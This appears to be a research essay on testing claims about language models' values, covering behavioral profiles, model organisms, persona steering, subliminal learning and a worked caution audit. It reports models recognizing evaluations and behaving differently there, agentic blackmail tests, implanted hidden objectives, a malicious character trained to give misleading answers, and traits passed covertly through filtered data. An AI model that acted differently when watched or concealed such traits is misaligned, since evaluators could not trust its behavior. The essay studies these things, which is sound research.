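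These tests are a clear improvement on self-description, but they measure the advice a model gives other people when told not to hedge. The human majority is a reference point, not a correct answer, so a model that departs from it may have different values or poorer judgment. The study also did not check whether a model that gives impulsive advice acts impulsively when it controls a budget.

### Profiles drawn from behavior

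Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was wrong about its guardedness, but the model may still have a stable level of guardedness, since people and judges largely agreed on how guarded it was. Failed self-reports are evidence against profiles built from questionnaires, but they don't show whether a profile built from behavior, such as Anthropic's conversation-based axes, can predict behavior elsewhere.

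Forecasts work very well when the new choices closely resemble the old ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. They then assigned each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favored it. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside, compared with 50% for guessing. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and behavior, so a coherent ranking of outcomes need not affect how a model acts when an outcome is at stake.

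In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' choices in one game also helped predict their choices in another. The models played three social dilemmas, which are games where a player's own payoff conflicts with other goals. When asked separately about their preferences, models without an assigned priority seemed to care more about others and the environment than their play suggested. However, the researchers used persona prompts to create different priorities, so the predictions may have worked by recovering the prompt rather than a value the model has by default.

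The broadest evidence comes from *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied how agents carry out everyday tasks such as planning a trip. The paper defined 23 habits, including whether an agent asks the user questions first and whether it states its assumptions. An LLM labeled these habits in records of eight models at work. A classifier trained on the labels from some tasks could tell pairs of models apart on an unseen task 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the labels were ratings of Schwartz's ten values instead, it succeeded 72.8% of the time.

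Working habits therefore carry over to new tasks better than value ratings do. One reason may be that the judges agreed much less about values than about habits (0.38 versus 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 72.8% is also weak evidence for values in particular, because a judge may give similar value ratings to answers in a similar style. Recognizing a model is also different from predicting what it will choose when honesty conflicts with a user's wishes. In other work, behavior on one test has predicted behavior on another only when the two were closely related, as with AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. The propensity ratings of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues improved forecasts for unseen benchmarks only slightly.

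Blandfort and Pawar obtained the most discouraging result for behavioral profiles. They had another model write new scenarios from a description of each test situation, then measured how the tested model behaved in them. Its behavior in the new scenarios correlated at only 0.14, on average, with its behavior in the original test. The exception was a test of harmful acts by agents, such as blackmail, where the correlation was 0.56. The new scenarios may have been poor copies of the originals, so the models may still have stable dispositions. Even so, an evaluator can't write a few scenarios about caution and assume that the results will hold for caution in general.

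### Tests that a model can recognize

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and questionnaires are especially easy to recognize. Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait. The models did well on the established questionnaires (average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) but very poorly on the everyday responses (0.09). The researchers then reworded the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. After the rewording, the intended trait explained 24% of the variance on the Big Five questionnaire, down from 49%. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. Part of what looks like a coherent personality therefore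 comes from the model recognizing what each item is about.

Models may also recognize realistic tests as evaluations, and Blandfort and Pawar warn that their controls can't detect when this happens. Some frontier models hardly ever misbehaved in the agent tests, which could reflect this recognition instead of a disposition to behave well.

Recognizing the evaluator's prompts distorts a comparison most when some models do it more than others. Suppose two models each warn 60% of real users about a risky plan. One recognizes the evaluator's prompts and warns 90% of the time there, while the other still warns 60% of the time. The profile will show a difference of 30 percentage points in caution, even though both models warn real users equally often.

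## How to test a claim about a model's values

When a profile fails to predict behavior, either the test is poor or the model has no stable value to measure. Researchers can't easily tell which with commercial models, because nobody has an independent record of their values. They can get around this by training models to have particular values or styles, then checking whether the test detects them.

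Researchers already evaluate other tools on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately implanted behavior. *AuditBench* (2026) uses them to compare methods for detecting hidden behaviors. It also describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it was.

### Four copies of one model

The most informative design uses four copies of the same base model. Researchers leave one copy unchanged, make one more cautious, make one wordier, and make both changes to the fourth. They then measure each copy's style and run the value test they want to check. The table shows invented results for two caution tests.

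| Copy | Style score | Caution, test 1 | Caution, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| More cautious | 21 | 70 | 70 |
| Wordier | 80 | 51 | 62 |
| Both | 81 | 71 | 82 |

A test passes if each of its scores, for value and for style, changes only when the trait it measures changes. Making a model more cautious raises its caution score by 20 points on both test 1 and test 2, but making it wordier raises that score by 1 point on test 1 and 12 on test 2. Researchers who had trained only a more cautious copy of the model, and not a wordier one, would have approved test 2, because it detects the change in caution as well as test 1 does.

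The fourth copy shows whether the two changes interact. If that copy scored 90 on test 1 instead of 71, the test would be more sensitive to caution in wordy models than in terse ones, so comparisons between the two would be unreliable.

Researchers can check a test of values on a model trained to hold a known value, but the check is only as good as that training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should reliably show the intended behavior and remain about as capable as its base. Most of the earlier projects it reviews reported on the behavior but not on whether the model had kept its knowledge and general chat ability. To avoid circularity, researchers also need evidence of the implanted value from outside the test they are checking, such as decisions that involve no prose.

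### Training style and values separately

The closest existing experiment to this design is in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). O'Brien, Young and colleagues fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on about 18,000 conversations containing harmful advice on money, medicine and extreme sports. Four other versions of the data gave the same advice in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or poetic language. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both the harmful advice and the style.

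The researchers then tried to block only the harm. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a specially marked context, and they put that marker in the fine-tuning prompts. Without the marker, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had not read the documents. Its misbehavior on other tests fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The new writing styles still carried over to varying degrees.

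This is good evidence that training can separate harmful advice from style. But the experiment didn't include models trained on safe advice in the same styles, so it can't show whether style alone would change the misbehavior scores. The method also didn't work reliably in the 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models of the same family, and a simpler method worked better: putting an instruction to give harmful advice in the fine-tuning prompts.

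Changing a model's style without changing its other behavior can be hard. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had a language model rewrite the answers in 1,617 conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the results. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points.

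Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be why the warm models made more errors. When two models were trained on cold versions of the same conversations, the change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only the smallest lost much general knowledge.

If a value score changes when a model's style is changed, either the test may be flawed or the style change may have altered the value too. For example, if warmth training makes a model more willing to endorse false beliefs, a perfect honesty test should detect this, even though the researchers meant to alter only the style. Tests in which the model doesn't write prose help distinguish the two cases. If the warm model also ticks "correct" on a form beside the user's false statement, more than its tone has changed.

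### Character training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a method for giving a model a whole character. It has three steps:

1. The researchers write about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A larger model answers prompts in that character, and the smaller model learns to prefer those answers to its own.
3. The smaller model writes 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on them.

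Researchers trained 11 characters into each of three small models. Most, such as the sarcastic and poetic ones, were mainly styles. Three directly concerned values: one put human flourishing first, one was loving, and one was malicious.

To measure the change, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive," without saying which. A judge guessed from the answer which trait the model had chosen, and the researchers used 25,000 of these guesses to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. The trained characters also persisted better than prompted ones when the models were told to stop role-playing.

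This shows that training can give different models a similar and fairly durable character, but not how much of that character consists of values. The judge inferred the traits from prose, and many of the trait words describe how a model speaks. Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes "manner over content." When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own voice. If a test without prose confirmed that their choices had stayed the same, such models could fill the cell of a crossed design where only style changes.

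Ability test scores fell the most for the malicious character. Llama's score on MMLU, the knowledge benchmark, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, compared with 65.3% for the loving version. But the malicious character's description included an instruction to give plausible, misleading answers. Some of the drop may therefore come from the new disposition rather than from lost ability, and adjusting for MMLU would then remove part of the difference in disposition that the researchers had created.

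### Steering traits inside the network

Researchers can also change a trait without retraining the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is the average of these activations when the model shows a trait minus the average when it doesn't. Adding the vector while the model writes usually strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

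A crossed design requires moving two traits independently. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) added steering vectors for two traits at once to Qwen3-8B, covering all 171 pairs of 19 traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 both were much weaker than when steered alone. They always steered at maximum strength, so traits might combine better under weaker steering. They also recorded only whether the two steered traits survived, which doesn't show whether steering one trait leaves the other unchanged.

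Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering a model during training can change how often it refuses harmful requests while barely changing its MMLU score. They fine-tuned models on data that encourages hallucination while adding a hallucination vector, so that the models would have less need to learn the trait, then removed the vector for testing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22%, while hallucination stayed at 94.6%. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so an evaluator who checked only ability would have missed the change in refusals.

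The vector may not be the main reason. Without steering, harmful requests succeeded 61% of the time after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on data encouraging sycophancy. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the steering may largely have prevented that. Each result comes from a single run.

How much steering affects ability depends on the model and the task. In *Persona Matters* (2026), steering changed the quality of short answers by an average of 0.172 in a 4-billion-parameter model but only 0.021 in a 32-billion-parameter one, and affected literary questions more than factual ones. *PERSONA* (2026) reports no loss on MMLU, but its method sets the steering strength automatically, and the strength was near zero on that test, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of stronger steering.

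### Behavioral mode axes

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) combines steering with a test based on concrete situations. The test has 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behavior, including organization, financial risk and yielding to pressure. Each offers two sensible options, such as leaving 30 jumbled spice jars as they are or arranging them alphabetically. A model faces the scenarios in four roles: choosing for itself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task, and carrying out a task.

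A model's profile is, for each pattern, the share of scenarios in which the model takes a given side. Within a role, profiles from two random halves of the scenarios had a correlation of 0.933. Profiles from different roles had an average correlation of 0.76, and the correlation was 0.63 between the role where the model chooses for itself and the role where it carries out a task. A profile from one role is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to another.

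To steer a pattern, the researchers wrote reasons for each option and subtracted the average activations for one set of reasons from those for the other. They call the result a behavioral mode axis. Across seven models, steering in one direction raised the share choosing the target option from 21.3% to 82.7%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 9.6%. Axes built from reasons for choosing for oneself also steered choices in the other three roles.

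The axes were much less specific than a crossed design requires. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the matching axis moved choices by 77.9 points between the two extremes, but almost perpendicular axes for other patterns still moved them by 42.8 points. Random directions of the same strength moved them by only 9.1 points, so disruption alone can't explain the spillover. The looser, riskier or more compliant option was always labeled A, so a general pull toward A or toward looser behavior could account for some of the spillover. Swapping the labels would help separate these two explanations.

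The same choice can also come from different motives. Liu and colleagues built a second set of axes from descriptions of the actions instead of the reasons. Llama left its groceries in their bags with either kind of axis. With the reason-based axis, it explained that this felt more spontaneous and flexible, but with the action-based axis, it said it wasn't in the mood to unpack. A test that recorded only the choice couldn't distinguish spontaneity from apathy. An evaluator can separate them by changing the situation, for example by making the spontaneous option take more effort.

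### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a more surprising obstacle to changing one thing at a time. In experiments that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that could refer to the trait, then fine-tune a "student," a copy of the teacher's base model, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the teacher's, while a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher doesn't.

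van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing).

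The training also changed other behavior. Qwen students trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers gave a valid one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%. Those trained on numbers from teachers that favored a politician became less likely to refuse to name a politician. Training on a single set of number lists could therefore change a model's preference, answer format and refusal habit together.

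The effect is fragile, however. Ministral 8B showed almost none of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when every weight was trained. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% with an empty prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. The link to LoRA is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is so widely used. Maiya and colleagues trained their characters with it, and Ibrahim and colleagues used it for their open-weight models.

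Some evidence suggests the same effect occurs in ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on a teacher's paraphrases, which were supposed to keep the original meaning. Two of five animal preferences passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The researchers inspected flagged samples by hand but didn't have people check how faithful the paraphrases were overall, so small differences in meaning may have remained. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden trait can pass to a model through the judge's scores alone.

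Researchers therefore cannot safely assume that training a model on a style leaves its values unchanged, even when a reader can tell style and values apart in the text. To make a copy wordier, they should have the unchanged base model write the wordy training data, not a model with a different value. They should also train a control copy on plain answers from the same source, and test every copy under several system prompts. Restyling answers before a judge scores them is still a reasonable control, because the judge reads the text without being trained on it.

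### When style is part of the value

Before removing the influence of style or ability from a score, an evaluator has to decide what causes what. In a simple causal diagram, a model's value, wordiness and capability each affect its caution score. If model A is wordier and more capable than model B for reasons unrelated to that value, both differences are confounds, and the evaluator should remove their effects from the score.

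But the value may also affect length. A model that cares about risk may write more because it has more risks to explain. The value then affects the score partly through length, and holding length constant removes that part of the effect.

Suppose one extra unit of caution raises the score by 2 points directly and also adds 100 words, which raise it by another point. The full effect of caution is 3 points, and adjusting for length reduces the estimate to 2. If the 100 words come from a habit of writing long responses instead, 2 is correct and 3 is too high. The same responses fit both explanations, so we can't tell which is right from statistics alone.

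An evaluator can test whether a model writes longer answers in response to risk by varying how risky the question is and comparing the lengths. If model A writes 400 words about a risky loan and 80 about where to have lunch, while model B writes 80 about both, A's extra length is probably a response to risk. If A also writes 400 words about lunch, the extra length is probably a habit.

The choice also depends on the claim. A company choosing a model may want to know how many warnings its customers will see, and the unadjusted estimate is enough for that. A claim that one model gives more weight to risk needs evidence that the difference doesn't come from habit. Capability is usually a confound for such a claim, but the malicious version of Llama shows that a low ability score can itself reflect a disposition.

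Evaluators should usually report a difference both before and after adjusting for style features such as length. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised errors by 7.43 points before adjusting for length and 6.99 points after. The warm answers were 143 characters shorter on average, and each 100-character decrease was associated with 0.32 points more errors, so length could account for only about half a point. Readers can accept that warmth training raised errors without deciding whether brevity was a confound or part of being warm. If an adjustment reduced a difference from 24 points to 4, the claim would depend almost entirely on how readers answered that question.

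### A table of traits and methods

Model organisms show whether a test can detect a known change, but evaluators also need to know whether the test works on ordinary models. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example below, a questionnaire and choices in realistic scenarios are each used to measure caution and warmth across a panel of models. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely each measure agrees with itself.

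| | Caution, questionnaire | Warmth, questionnaire | Caution, choices | Warmth, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | (0.92) | | | |
| Warmth, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Caution, choices | 0.45 | 0.13 | (0.80) | |
| Warmth, choices | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.78) |

The evaluator first checks the correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods. Both are 0.45, which is reasonable evidence of convergence. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and they do (0.13). They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. This holds for the choices (0.20) but not for the questionnaire (0.60), whose caution score correlates more strongly with its warmth score than with the models' cautious choices.

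If both methods reflect the traits equally well and each adds its own bias, the traits themselves account for a correlation of about 0.13 between caution and warmth. The correlation in the questionnaire scores is 0.60, so about 47% of the variance in those scores comes from the method, compared with only 7% for the choices.

In practice, two measures of the same trait often disagree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two programs that infer psychological profiles from text, and their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The paper attributes this to the programs' different absolute values, but correlation doesn't depend on absolute values. It also notes that scores for different traits had low correlations, which normally counts in a test's favor but doesn't here, because two methods that agree on nothing will always show low correlations.

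The methods must also differ in more than name. Two LLM judges reading the same answers are nearly one method, since they may be biased toward the same style of prose. The panel of models must be large as well. With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.07 to 0.72, which is too wide for the evaluator to be confident that the questionnaire had failed.

### A worked audit

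Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that model A is more cautious than model B. She collects 2,000 risky financial plans from users and writes two draft replies to each, one advising the user to go ahead and one advising them to wait. Each model picks the draft it would send, and its score is the percentage of its picks that advise waiting. The numbers in the table are invented. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible gap between the models' scores, depending on what the models would have picked when they refused to pick.

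| Step | A | B | Gap (points) | Gap allowing for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 78% | 54% | 24 | |
| Both orders | 72% | 56% | 16 | |
| Refusals included | 72% | 56% | 16 | 6.6 to 21.6 |
| Drafts restyled | 66% | 57% | 9 | 0.3 to 15.3 |
| Risk understood by both | 67% | 61% | 6 | −2.7 to 12.4 |

**Counterbalancing.** In the original test, the draft advising the user to wait always came second. With the order reversed, A picks it 66% of the time instead of 78%, and B picks it 58% instead of 54%. Averaging the two orders cuts the gap between the models from 24 points to 16. The evaluator can now claim that position alone doesn't explain why A picks these drafts more often than B, at least when both models answer.

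Model A picks a draft for 90% of the plans and model B for 95%, and they refuse the rest. If A had advised going ahead in every case it refused, and B had advised waiting, the gap would be 6.6 points. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 21.6 points. A advises waiting more often in both cases, so the evaluator can extend her claim to all 2,000 plans, but she should report the range.

The drafts that advise waiting are longer and more hedged, so the evaluator restyles the drafts and tests every pairing of long, hedged versions and short, plain ones. The gap falls from 16 points to 9. She may claim that A prefers the advice to wait, and not only the way it was written. She should still report the original 16-point gap, because A's caution might show partly as a preference for hedged replies.

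**Capability matching.** In separate chats, the evaluator asks both models what each user stands to lose. Both answer correctly for 75% of the plans, and on those the gap in how often they favor waiting is 6 points, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. On the other 25%, the gap is 18 points (63% against 45%), so much of the earlier gap came from plans where at least one model missed the risk. She can claim that A favors waiting somewhat more often even when both models understand the danger.

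That claim covers only the plans both models answer, because the range allowing for refusals now includes zero. Even if B would have advised waiting every time it refused, A would still lead if it would have advised waiting in more than about 27% of its own refusals. This seems likely, since A advises waiting in 67% of its answers, but the evaluator hasn't shown it.

The evidence so far concerns only a choice between drafts, so the evaluator adds a held-out test. Before looking at any results, she predicts that A will check with the user before an irreversible bank transfer more often than B will. She confirms that both models know the transfers can't be undone, then gives each one 400 tasks as an agent. A checks 58% of the time and B 49%, a gap of 9 points with a sampling error of about 7 points. In another 400 tasks, where the models can permanently delete a user's files, A checks 61% of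 the time and B 62%.

The evaluator can now claim that A is modestly more cautious than B with users' money, both as an adviser and as an agent, but not that A is more cautious in general. Even the narrower claim needs further tests, because with only two models, a prediction about which will score higher has an even chance of being right by luck.
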